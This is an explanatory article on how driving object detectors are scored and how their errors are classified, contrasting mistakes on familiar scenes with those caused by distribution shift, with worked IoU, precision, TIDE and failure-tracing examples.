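# Performance-related errors in object detection for driving, and how they differ from errors caused by distribution shift

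## How a driving detector works and what counts as an error

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in a sensor reading, marks where each one is and labels its type. In automated cars the detector is usually a neural network, and the software that plans the car's path relies on it for the locations of pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Some detection errors occur on scenes like those in the network's training data, while others occur because the scene differs from that data.

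Suppose a pedestrian comes out from behind a parked van on a city street in ordinary daylight, in clear view of a car's camera. The detector returns boxes for the van and the cars ahead but not for the pedestrian, even though its training images included thousands of people in similar places. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, a paper on catching missed objects during driving, call this kind of failure silent because the rest of the output looks sound and the planning software receives no sign that a person is missing.

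A detector that has classes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians but none for animals cannot correctly label a deer standing in the car's lane. It may draw a box round the deer and label it a cyclist, or it may return nothing. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) give an unfamiliar animal in front of the car as an example of a novel object, one whose class is not among those the detector can name. They treat a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car as a risky but known situation.

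Missing the pedestrian is a performance-related error, while the problem with the deer comes from distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the scenes the training data came from and the scenes the car encounters in use.

### What the detector receives and returns

A car may carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Most pedestrian detectors work mainly from camera images because images carry much richer detail than lidar or radar readings (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*). For each image, the detector returns a list of detections, each with the coordinates of a rectangular box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1. Lidar detectors return a similar list with three-dimensional boxes.

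Detectors commonly use one of two designs. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, generally divide the image into a grid and predict class probabilities and box coordinates for each cell in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. Wörmann and colleagues describe two-stage detectors as more accurate but much slower.

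A driving detector learns from labelled images. Human annotators draw a box round each road user and give it a class, and these boxes and classes are the ground truth. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its output and the ground truth. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) take a typical approach. They start with detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, train them further on driving images, and then freeze the weights. One of their driving datasets, KITTI, has 7,481 labelled images, which they split into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

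They also merge the original categories into two classes, Vehicle (car, van, truck, bus) and People (pedestrian, cyclist, rider). After the merger, confusing a van with a bus no longer counts as an error. The engineers' choice of classes determines which confusions count as errors and which objects count as novel.

### Why the test images stand for the training distribution

The test images matter because a large network can fit the quirks of individual training images, noise included, and so score better on them than it deserves. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, state the underlying idea for a classifier h. Its generalization error is

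R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y],

the probability that its answer on an input x differs from the correct label y, when x and y come at random from the data distribution. Nobody can compute R(h), because nobody has the whole distribution. Engineers can, however, average the errors over m labelled examples that the model did not learn from:

R̂(h) = (number of examples with h(x) ≠ y) / m.

If those examples come from the same distribution as the training set, the average estimates the true error. Researchers therefore usually collect one dataset, hold part of it out, and treat the score on that part as the score on familiar input.

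How driving data is split matters because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues split nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, by whole scenes, so that no scene appears in two partitions. Even with a clean split, the test set represents only what the collectors recorded. Mohseni and colleagues cite work showing that the fixed test set of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, covers too little of the visual world to judge the best classifiers reliably. Similarly, a held-out fifth of KITTI can be used to estimate how well a detector does on more KITTI data, but not how well it would do in another city in winter.

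### From boxes to scores

To score a detector, evaluators first check whether each output box is close enough to a labelled one. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels to one side. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At 15 pixels it falls to 0.45. For a car 120 pixels wide, the same 15-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.78. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a shift that still counts as a match for a wide object can therefore count as an error for a narrow one.

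Keser and Knoll then match each output box to the labelled box of the same class with the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is at least 0.5. A matched output box is a true positive, an unmatched output box is a false positive, or false detection, and an unmatched labelled object is a false negative, or missed object. Because matches must agree in class, a cyclist with a well-placed box classified as "pedestrian" counts as two errors, a missed cyclist and a false pedestrian, unless the engineers have merged the two classes. Duplicate boxes also count as errors. Under the rules of *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, an influential benchmark, five boxes on one object counted as one correct detection and four false ones.

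Failing to detect the deer may not count as an error under this scoring. If the annotators labelled only the classes on the detector's list, the ground truth has no box for the deer, and a detector that returns nothing is scored as having made no errors on that image.

Other matching rules exist. For lidar detection, Yatbaz and colleagues match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground and accept anything of the right class within 3 metres. By this fairly generous standard they checked CenterPoint, a well-known lidar detector, on a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. It missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15.25%. (A box more than 3 metres off counts there as a miss, so some of these objects did get a box, in the wrong place.)

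Annotators don't label empty regions, so true negatives have no clear count. This makes plain accuracy uninformative for detectors, as *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) points out. Researchers use precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of output boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number it missed.

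Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. Suppose a small test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns five pedestrian boxes. Going down the list from the most confident box gives these running totals:

| Confidence score | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
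| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system keeps two boxes, both correct, and misses two of the four pedestrians. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds three pedestrians and accepts one false detection. Whether the system detects the pedestrian scored 0.55 therefore depends on the threshold, not on the network's weights. The fourth pedestrian has no matching box at any threshold.

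Average precision condenses the table into one number. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the procedure, which is to rank the boxes by confidence, plot precision against recall, smooth the curve by interpolation and take the area beneath it. A common way to smooth the curve is to give each recall level the highest precision found at that level or any higher one, which makes the area here 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.69. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), the standard summary score for a detector. The older Pascal convention sets the IoU threshold at 0.5. COCO's main score averages over the ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 listed in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*, so tighter boxes score higher.

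mAP is good for ranking detectors and poor for finding individual failures. Keser and Knoll avoid it when they label frames as right or wrong, because averaging within and across classes can hide a single missed object. They call a frame an error if even one labelled road user goes unmatched. For a question about pedestrians in the road, that is the more sensible count.

### The two classes of error

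The training distribution is the population of scenes from which the training data is drawn, including how often each kind of scene occurs. A performance-related error is a wrong output on an input from this distribution. An error caused by distribution shift is a wrong output that occurs because the input differs from the training distribution, such as when a detector trained on daytime images is used at night.

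A detector can make an error on an unfamiliar input without the unfamiliarity being the cause. Mohseni and colleagues define distributional error as the increase in a model's error when training and test data no longer share a distribution. Suppose a detector trained on daytime images misses one pedestrian in ten by day and three in ten at night. The distributional error is the additional two in ten, and the detector would have missed some of the pedestrians it misses at night in daylight too.

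Both definitions depend on the training set. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case, the field's term for a rare and difficult situation, as an input and label with a probability close to zero under the observed training data. Adding such data to the training set removes the corner case. They criticise older catalogues that list situations without reference to data. One such catalogue classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, though BMW's and Daimler's conditionally automated systems operated only in traffic jams. Likewise, a missed deer becomes a performance-related error once the training set contains enough labelled deer.

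It is harder to say where the training distribution ends. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brighten an image classifier's test images in steps, and its accuracy drops from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. They find no principled way to decide at which step the images leave the training distribution, and argue that only the training images themselves are certain to be inside it. By convention, researchers treat the held-out test split as in-distribution and choose another set to represent out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are those judged not to come from the training distribution.

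Performance-related errors and errors caused by distribution shift are most often confused when a scene is rare. A person on crutches may appear in one training image out of fifty thousand. If such people are about equally rare on the road, both the scene and its frequency match the training distribution, so failing to detect the person is a performance-related error. Rarity alone does not make an input out-of-distribution (OOD), though many authors write as if it did.

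### What the surveys call them

In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman (2023) review methods for introspection, their term for detecting perception errors while the car drives. The term covers both out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and errors that stem from the model's own uncertainty. They warn that detecting OOD inputs may not be enough, because it can miss the detector's errors on objects in familiar scenes.

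*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) divides errors more finely, into in-distribution errors, novelty, distributional shift and adversarial inputs. It illustrates in-distribution errors with the test splits of standard benchmarks, where the leading COCO detector then had an mAP of about 63%. Its example of novelty is a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with no class for dogs. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) uses a coarser division into generalization errors (also called in-distribution errors), OOD errors and adversarial attacks.

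| Work | Errors on familiar input | Errors on input unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mohseni and colleagues | generalization error | distributional error |
| Yatbaz and colleagues (survey) | errors from the model's uncertainty | novel or OOD input |
| Ferreira and colleagues | in-distribution errors | novelty; distributional shift |
| Schotschneider and colleagues | generalization or in-distribution errors | OOD errors |

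Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Ferreira and colleagues class underrepresented rare conditions as OOD threats. Schotschneider and colleagues count unusual poses as OOD, yet they also name a lack of diversity in the training data as a cause of generalization errors. That second claim is hard to reconcile with their own definition, because an input showing a real variation that is entirely missing from the training data does not come from the training distribution.

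The same term can even have opposite meanings in different papers. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) uses "lack of generalization" for poor performance on data that differs from the training distribution, such as rare, novel or adversarial conditions. In the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, which two of the same three authors co-wrote, a generalization error is one on data from the same distribution. The 2026 paper states that no common taxonomy of neural-network limitations exists. Safety engineers use other terms. ISO's international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) distinguishes "performance insufficiencies" from "insufficiencies of specification", and this distinction does not depend on the training data. Readers therefore have to check which inputs an author means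 by "generalization" or "performance".

A detector can also produce wrong outputs because of a deliberate attack, such as a printed pattern that makes it fail, or a hardware fault that corrupts the network's computations. These errors have separate causes and fall outside the comparison between familiar and shifted inputs.

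## The kinds of wrong output

Matching boxes to labelled objects divides a detector's mistakes into missed objects and false detections, which is too coarse for most engineering purposes. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and the detector's box is 15 pixels to one side. The IoU of 0.45 is too low for a match, so the evaluator records a missed pedestrian and a false detection, even though the detector found the person and only misplaced the box. It would record the same two errors if the detector had overlooked the person and drawn a box around a lamp post.

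Researchers have built many tools for sorting errors more finely. Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022) survey 29 of them that need only a model's inputs and outputs. They trace the approach to a 2009 pedestrian benchmark by Dollár and colleagues, which split scores by the pedestrians' size, box shape and occlusion. Several recent papers on driving use the error types from TIDE, a later toolbox.

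### TIDE's six types

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts each false detection by its highest IoU with a labelled object and by whether the classes agree. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 counts as well placed, and one below 0.1 counts as lying on background. The toolbox measures how much each type of error matters by applying a correction specific to that type.

| Type | Highest IoU | Class | Correction |
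|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.5 or more | wrong | change the class |
| Localization | 0.1 to 0.5 | right | move the box onto the object |
| Classification and localization | 0.1 to 0.5 | wrong | delete the box |
| Duplicate | 0.5 or more | right, but a higher-scoring box already has the object | delete the box |
| Background | under 0.1 | any | delete the box |
| Missed | no classification or localization error accounts for the object | none | take the object out of the count |

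If the pedestrian's box shifts sideways by s pixels, its IoU is (40 − s) / (40 + s). The box is correct for shifts of up to 13 pixels. A shift of 14 to 32 pixels is a localization error, and TIDE does not also record a missed pedestrian, because the localization error already accounts for the person. At 33 pixels or more, the IoU is under 0.1, so the box becomes a background error and the pedestrian counts as missed.

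A well-placed box that calls a cyclist a pedestrian is likewise one classification error, whereas plain matching counted it as two errors. If the annotators left the deer from the opening example unlabelled, a "cyclist" box around it is a background error, the same as a box on empty pavement. We therefore can't tell from the error type whether the detector failed on a familiar scene or met a novel object.

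The error types also do not identify the faulty part of the network. TIDE uses only output files, so it cannot test the assumption that a localization error comes from the component that places boxes, which *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) points out is a natural assumption to make.

### What each type costs

A simple count of errors gives a false detection with a score of 0.05 the same weight as one with a score of 0.95, although the low-scoring box hardly affects average precision (AP). Bolya and colleagues instead correct all errors of one type, leave the rest alone, and record the gain:

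ΔAP = AP after the correction − AP before it.

In the earlier example of four pedestrians and five boxes, with an average precision of 0.69, suppose the false box scored 0.70 lies on a wall and the one scored 0.30 fits the fourth pedestrian loosely, with an IoU of 0.45. The detector then has one background error and one localization error.

| Errors corrected | Average precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
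| none | 0.6875 | |
| background | 0.7500 | 0.0625 |
| localization | 0.9000 | 0.2125 |
| background and localization | 1.0000 | 0.3125 |

Localization matters more here, by a factor of over three. The analysis tool that comes with COCO instead corrects one error type after another and keeps the earlier corrections in place, so the gain it measures for an error type can depend on the order, even with the same detector and errors. In the example, correcting the background error adds 0.10 if localization is corrected first, but only 0.0625 if background is corrected first.

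The order in which errors are corrected matters because of how average precision is calculated. False detections appear in the denominator of precision, so removing one has a larger effect when few others remain. Correcting localization errors also raises recall, so any later gain in precision applies to more of the precision-recall curve. Error types corrected late in the sequence therefore look worse than they are. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order for Mask R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, background errors appeared to matter much less. They also object that, in practice, engineers never have a detector with no localization errors left and all its background errors intact.

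The gains measured separately for each error type do not add up to the total loss. In the example, the two gains sum to 0.275, less than the 0.3125 needed for a perfect score. So a type's ΔAP shows how it ranks against other types, but not its share of the total loss.

Correcting for missed objects also involves a choice. Bolya and colleagues remove them from the count, as if the detector were as precise on them as on the objects it found. Adding the missing boxes instead would require giving each one a confidence score. A score of 1 would make misses seem to hurt performance a lot, while the lowest score would make them seem to hurt it little, especially for detectors that return many low-scoring boxes.

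In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) apply TIDE's error types to COCO and to BDD100K, a set of driving images from varied weather and times of day. They confirm that the number of errors does not match their effect on mAP. They therefore divide each type's mAP gain by its number of errors to get a weight per error. Their method estimates errors box by box, so it leaves out missed objects, which have no predicted box.

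The IoU threshold also changes which type looks worst. For Mask R-CNN on COCO, Bolya and colleagues report these gains in points of average precision:

| IoU threshold | Average precision | Localization | Missed | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 | 49.7 | 18.1 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 55.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, missed objects lower the score slightly more than badly placed boxes do. At 0.7, the pedestrian box that was 10 pixels off becomes an error, and localization errors lower the score the most. COCO's main score averages over thresholds up to 0.95, so it may reward tight boxes more than is useful for a planner that only needs confirmation that a person is there.

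### Error types on driving data

Bolya and colleagues also compared datasets, using Mask R-CNN on COCO and Cityscapes and the related Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC. Background errors dominated on Pascal VOC, while COCO had a mixture of false detections and misses. On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, most errors were missed objects and very few were background errors. They attribute the misses to the many small objects in street scenes. They suspect that background errors were rarer partly because the labelling is more thorough, since a correct box on an unlabelled object counts as false.

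Those detectors are now old, but small objects still cause errors. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) applies TIDE to drone images, where most objects are tiny. Even after changes to the model recovered some of these objects, misses lowered the score by 10.2 points and background errors lowered it by 6.4.

The most detailed recent figures for driving are about missed objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the nuScenes validation scenes, then checked which of the two had found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

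| Objects | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Bicycles | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

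Some of the "neither" pedestrians, who make up more than a third of the total, must be localization errors in TIDE's sense, not people that both detectors overlooked. Cao and colleagues say their label isolates missed objects, but a match requires an IoU over 0.3 in bird's-eye view. For a person whose box is 0.7 metres across, a position error of about 0.4 metres is enough to prevent a match. A car 4.5 metres long can be 2.4 metres out along its length and still match.

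The count also seems to include objects that the benchmark leaves out. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports roughly 122,000 in-range objects in the same scenes, and the official rules exclude any object without a lidar or radar return. The trend with distance is more reliable than the percentages. Cao and colleagues found that the percentages changed when they switched detectors, while the main patterns stayed the same.

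Summary scores by class give less information about the type of error. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), a detector trained on BDD100K's human labels had an average precision of 0.74 for cars, 0.51 for pedestrians, 0.31 for riders and zero for trains. The low score for riders could come from missed detections, loose bounding boxes or confusion with pedestrians.

Evidence on confusion between classes is mostly anecdotal. *FOMO-3D* (2026) shows highway scenes where a lidar detector labels a vehicle as a cyclist, and where the paper's own camera-and-lidar model labels a truck as a trailer. *Hard-Region Supervision* (2026) gives numbers from Waymo's driving data, though for models that label pixels instead of drawing boxes. Its new model improved most on trucks but found fewer of the pixels belonging to buses (recall fell by 3.6 points) and other large vehicles (16.1 points).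 The paper's hypothesis is that the model now assigns some of those pixels to trucks.

### Categories for pedestrians

TIDE treats a half-hidden person in a distant crowd and a person in full view ahead of the car as the same kind of miss. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, separate them. They use CityPersons, a set of pedestrian boxes for the Cityscapes images, together with the pixel-by-pixel labels that Cityscapes provides. If a person's visible pixels fill less than 60% of the box, the person is a candidate for one of three occlusion categories:

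- Environmental occlusion: objects such as cars, signs or plants hide part of the person, or the image edge cuts the person off.
- Crowd occlusion: other pedestrians hide part of the person.
- Ambiguous occlusion: both causes apply.

Clearly visible pedestrians count as foreground or background depending on the height of their boxes. The dividing line is based on emergency braking at 30 km/h. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car needs 12 metres to brake. Processing time adds 4 metres, the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car adds 4, and a margin adds 2. The total of 22 metres corresponds to a box about 190 pixels tall. The validation set has 348 foreground and 1,269 background pedestrians, plus 364 with environmental occlusion, 438 with crowd occlusion and 130 with ambiguous occlusion.

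False detections fall into three categories. A scale error is the wrong size, but its centre is close to a real pedestrian's. Any other false detection that overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.25 is a localization error. The rest are ghost detections, which the authors consider the most disruptive because no pedestrian is near them.

They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four backbones, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Their measure is the log-average miss rate, a geometric mean of the miss rate at nine settings that range from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. The usual benchmark applies it to a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, at least 50 pixels tall and 65% visible. The averages, in per cent, were:

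| Backbone | Reasonable subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, limiting only ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The benchmark ranks the backbones in the same order as the background column because small, distant pedestrians dominate the subset. FPN-ResNet-50 ranks last on the benchmark but second in the foreground. Its foreground lead over MDLA-UP-34 is too small to be reliable, since the confidence intervals overlap, but the benchmark is clearly a poor measure of how well a backbone detects nearby pedestrians.

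Feifel and colleagues also lowered the confidence threshold as far as 0.01 to see whether any foreground pedestrians remained undetected. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed at least one. The highest miss rate was 0.29%, or one pedestrian in 348. Lowering the threshold also led to more ghost detections, with 0.48 per image for the best detector. The detectors date from 2022, so the categories of error are more useful today than the rates.

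How often detectors miss pedestrians also depends on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares miss rates when a given joint is hidden and when it is visible. The average gap was 21.1 percentage points for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for points on the head. A parked car typically hides the legs, so a pedestrian behind one is hard to detect even on a familiar street.

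### Wrong distance, size, heading and speed

A three-dimensional box has more ways to be wrong. It needs a distance from the car, a length, width and height, and a heading, and some detectors also estimate speed. For detectors that use a single camera, distance is the main difficulty. A common method estimates it as

z = f · H / h,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H the object's real height and h its height in the image. Suppose f is 700 pixels and a car is 1.5 metres tall. At 10 metres the car is 105 pixels tall in the image, and measuring it one pixel too short adds 0.1 metres to the distance. At 40 metres it is about 26 pixels tall, and the same slip adds 1.6 metres.

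*Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) identifies distance estimation as the main source of error in single-camera detection. It also finds that the formula for distance is biased, because it gives the distance to the object's front surface instead of its centre. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) includes an error analysis on the KITTI-360 driving dataset, which also finds that distance estimation is the largest source of error.

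*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended TIDE to 3D boxes. It split localization errors into wrong position, wrong size and wrong heading, and added a ranking error for cases where a worse box has a higher confidence score than a better one. GUPNet, a single-camera detector, had an average precision of 14.8 on cars in KITTI at an IoU threshold of 0.7. Correcting localization errors would have added 69.9 points, and correcting misses only 1.7. The detector had found nearly all the cars but put them in the wrong place, mostly at the wrong distance.

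Ranking errors lowered GUPNet's average precision by another 15.1 points. Multiplying its confidence score by a second score for the certainty of the distance estimate reduced that loss to 10.8 points and raised average precision to 17.0.

These results depend heavily on the matching rule. If a detector places a 4.5-metre-long car 1.6 metres too far away but gets the rest of the box right, the box has an IoU of about 0.48 and fails KITTI's test. The nuScenes benchmark matches by the distance between centres and averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, as *DrivIng* (2026) describes. The same box fails at 0.5 and 1 metres and passes at 2 and 4. Ma and colleagues scored one camera detector's car detections both ways and got an average precision of 1.8 with an IoU threshold of 0.7 and 48.0 with centre distances.

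Centre distance does not account for size or heading, so nuScenes measures errors in those separately on the matched boxes, along with errors in position, speed and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked. Overlap can also miss heading errors. A box that points a car in exactly the opposite direction covers the same ground, so its IoU is perfect, but the planner would plan for a car driving the other way.

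*WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, adapts TIDE to use the distance between box centres. A predicted box is correct if it is within 2 metres of an object of its class, and an unmatched box within 4 metres of such an object is a localization error. In daylight, a camera-only detector had an average precision of 0.12 for pedestrians, compared with 0.71 for a lidar detector. The paper attributes the camera-only detector's weakness on such classes to poor distance estimates.

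Speed is the hardest of these quantities to score because the labels are imprecise. Annotators mark positions, and the benchmark computes speed from the change in position between labels. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) calculates that a position error of 0.5 metres, with labels every half second, can make the labelled speed wrong by 1 m/s.

Larger speed errors can come from distribution shift. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tested detectors trained on nuScenes in generated scenes where an emergency vehicle moves through traffic. The boxes were only 0.55 to 0.57 metres out of position on average, but the speeds were wrong by more than 3.1 m/s. *SIREN-Bench* rules out a mistake in units or axes and attributes the speed error to traffic that moves differently from that in the training data, such as queues that stop and start as a fast emergency vehicle passes.

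## Where inside the detector an object is lost

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces each missed object to the step in the network that lost it. The method covers two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, and one-stage detectors that start from a fixed grid of boxes, such as RetinaNet and the earlier YOLO models.

### Four steps and five failures

The backbone first turns the image into feature maps, coarse grids of numbers that describe each patch. Poor features can harm every later step, but Miller and colleagues do not count the backbone as a place where objects get lost, because it does not locate or classify anything itself.

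Next, the detector picks regions that might hold an object. It lays a dense grid of anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes and shapes, over the feature maps. In a two-stage detector, a small region proposal network adjusts each anchor and gives it an objectness score, an estimate of whether it contains an object of any class. Only the top-scoring boxes become proposals. A one-stage detector uses every anchor as a proposal. For a 640 × 480 image, Faster R-CNN has 1,000 proposals and RetinaNet has 163,206. If no proposal overlaps the pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.5, the miss is a proposal process failure. In a two-stage detector, this means either that no adjusted anchor fitted the pedestrian or that those that did had low objectness scores.

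Two components then work on every proposal. A box regressor shifts and resizes the box, and a classifier gives it a score for each class and for background. Three things can go wrong here:

- Regressor failure: a proposal fitted the pedestrian, but no box does after the adjustment.
- Interclass classification failure: a box fits, but its score is high enough only for a wrong class, such as cyclist.
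- Background classification failure: boxes fit, but none has a high enough score for any class.

The detector usually predicts several boxes for the same object, so its last step, called non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, usually 0.5. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. If a badly placed box scores higher than a well-placed one, this step deletes the well-placed box and the object goes unmatched. Miller and colleagues call this a classifier calibration failure because they attribute it to the scores rather than the deletion rule.

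### Assigning a miss to a step

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the network. For a missed object, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a score threshold of 0.3, it runs as follows:

1. Find the refined boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. If there are none, go to step 4.
2. If any of these boxes scores at least 0.3 for the correct class, return "classifier calibration".
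3. If any of them scores at least 0.3 for another class, return "interclass classification". Otherwise return "background classification".
4. If any proposal had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object before refinement, return "regressor". Otherwise return "proposal process".

For example, the pedestrian whose box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall might have three candidate boxes of the right size nearby. After refinement, box A might be 15 pixels too far right, B 6 pixels too far right and C 10 pixels too far left.

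| Box | IoU as proposed | IoU after refinement | Pedestrian score | Cyclist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The detector drops C because both its scores are under 0.3. A has the highest pedestrian score and overlaps B with an IoU of 0.63, so non-maximum suppression deletes B. Only A remains, and its IoU of 0.45 is too low for a match. The algorithm finds that B and C fit the pedestrian and that B scored 0.41 for the correct class, so it returns "classifier calibration". Small changes to the numbers lead to the other four answers:

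| Change to the example | Failure |
|---|---|
| B's pedestrian score is 0.25 | background classification |
| B's pedestrian score is 0.25 and C's cyclist score is 0.35 | interclass classification |
| Refinement leaves B and C with an IoU of 0.45 | regressor |
| B and C are also under 0.5 as proposals | proposal process |

The algorithm does not check whether a high score for another class belongs to a second real object. If someone is pushing a bicycle and the bicycle's box covers enough of the person, the algorithm counts the missed person as interclass confusion, even though the classifier was right about the bicycle.

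### What the experiment found

Miller and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO and tested them on 36,335 labelled objects in its validation images. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. (The paper also gives 30.0% for Faster R-CNN, but its count of 10,464 misses fits the lower figure.) The misses divided as follows:

| Failure | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
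| Proposal process | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Background classification | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Interclass classification | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Classifier calibration | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The classifier's three types of failure account for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's. Most often, the network had a box on the object but scored that box as background. The paper links this to a known imbalance in training, where boxes containing only background far outnumber those containing an object.

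The two detectors differ less than they appear to in the table. Faster R-CNN rejects background in the proposal network and again in the classifier, while RetinaNet does so only in the classifier. Proposal and background failures together total 78.2% for Faster R-CNN and 83.8% for RetinaNet.

The regressor could place many boxes inaccurately and still have a tiny share of the misses, because a miss counts against it only if every refined box is off target, and with a thousand or more proposals, one is usually close enough. With the threshold at 0.3, a pedestrian with a score of 0.29 and one with a score of 0.01 both count as background failures, though a slightly lower threshold would recover the first. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detections, shows a motorcycle that was missed because its score was only 0.13 and the threshold was 0.5, even though the parts of the image that supported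 the "motorcycle" score included the tank and the right throttle.

A stronger backbone hardly changed where in the detector objects were lost. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger ResNeXt-101 reduced Faster R-CNN's miss rate on COCO from 30.0% to 27.6%, but the share of misses caused by each type of failure changed by no more than two percentage points.

### Why a misplaced box can be the classifier's fault

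In the worked example, four of the five failures produce the same output, a single pedestrian box with an IoU of 0.45. The interclass failure adds a cyclist box. TIDE would classify the pedestrian box as a localization error each time, but the regressor causes the error in only one case. In the calibration and background cases, the network also produced a much better box, but the classifier scored it too low.

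This happens often on COCO. When Miller and colleagues sorted the same misses by TIDE's types, 41.6% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 39.5% of RetinaNet's involved a localization error, with or without a wrong class. Regressor and proposal failures together make up 22.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 6.0% of RetinaNet's. Even if all of those failures showed up as localization errors, the classifier would still be responsible for nearly half of Faster R-CNN's localization errors and about 85% of RetinaNet's. Improving the regressor would not address the errors caused by the classifier.

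### Other conditions, and the lack of driving data

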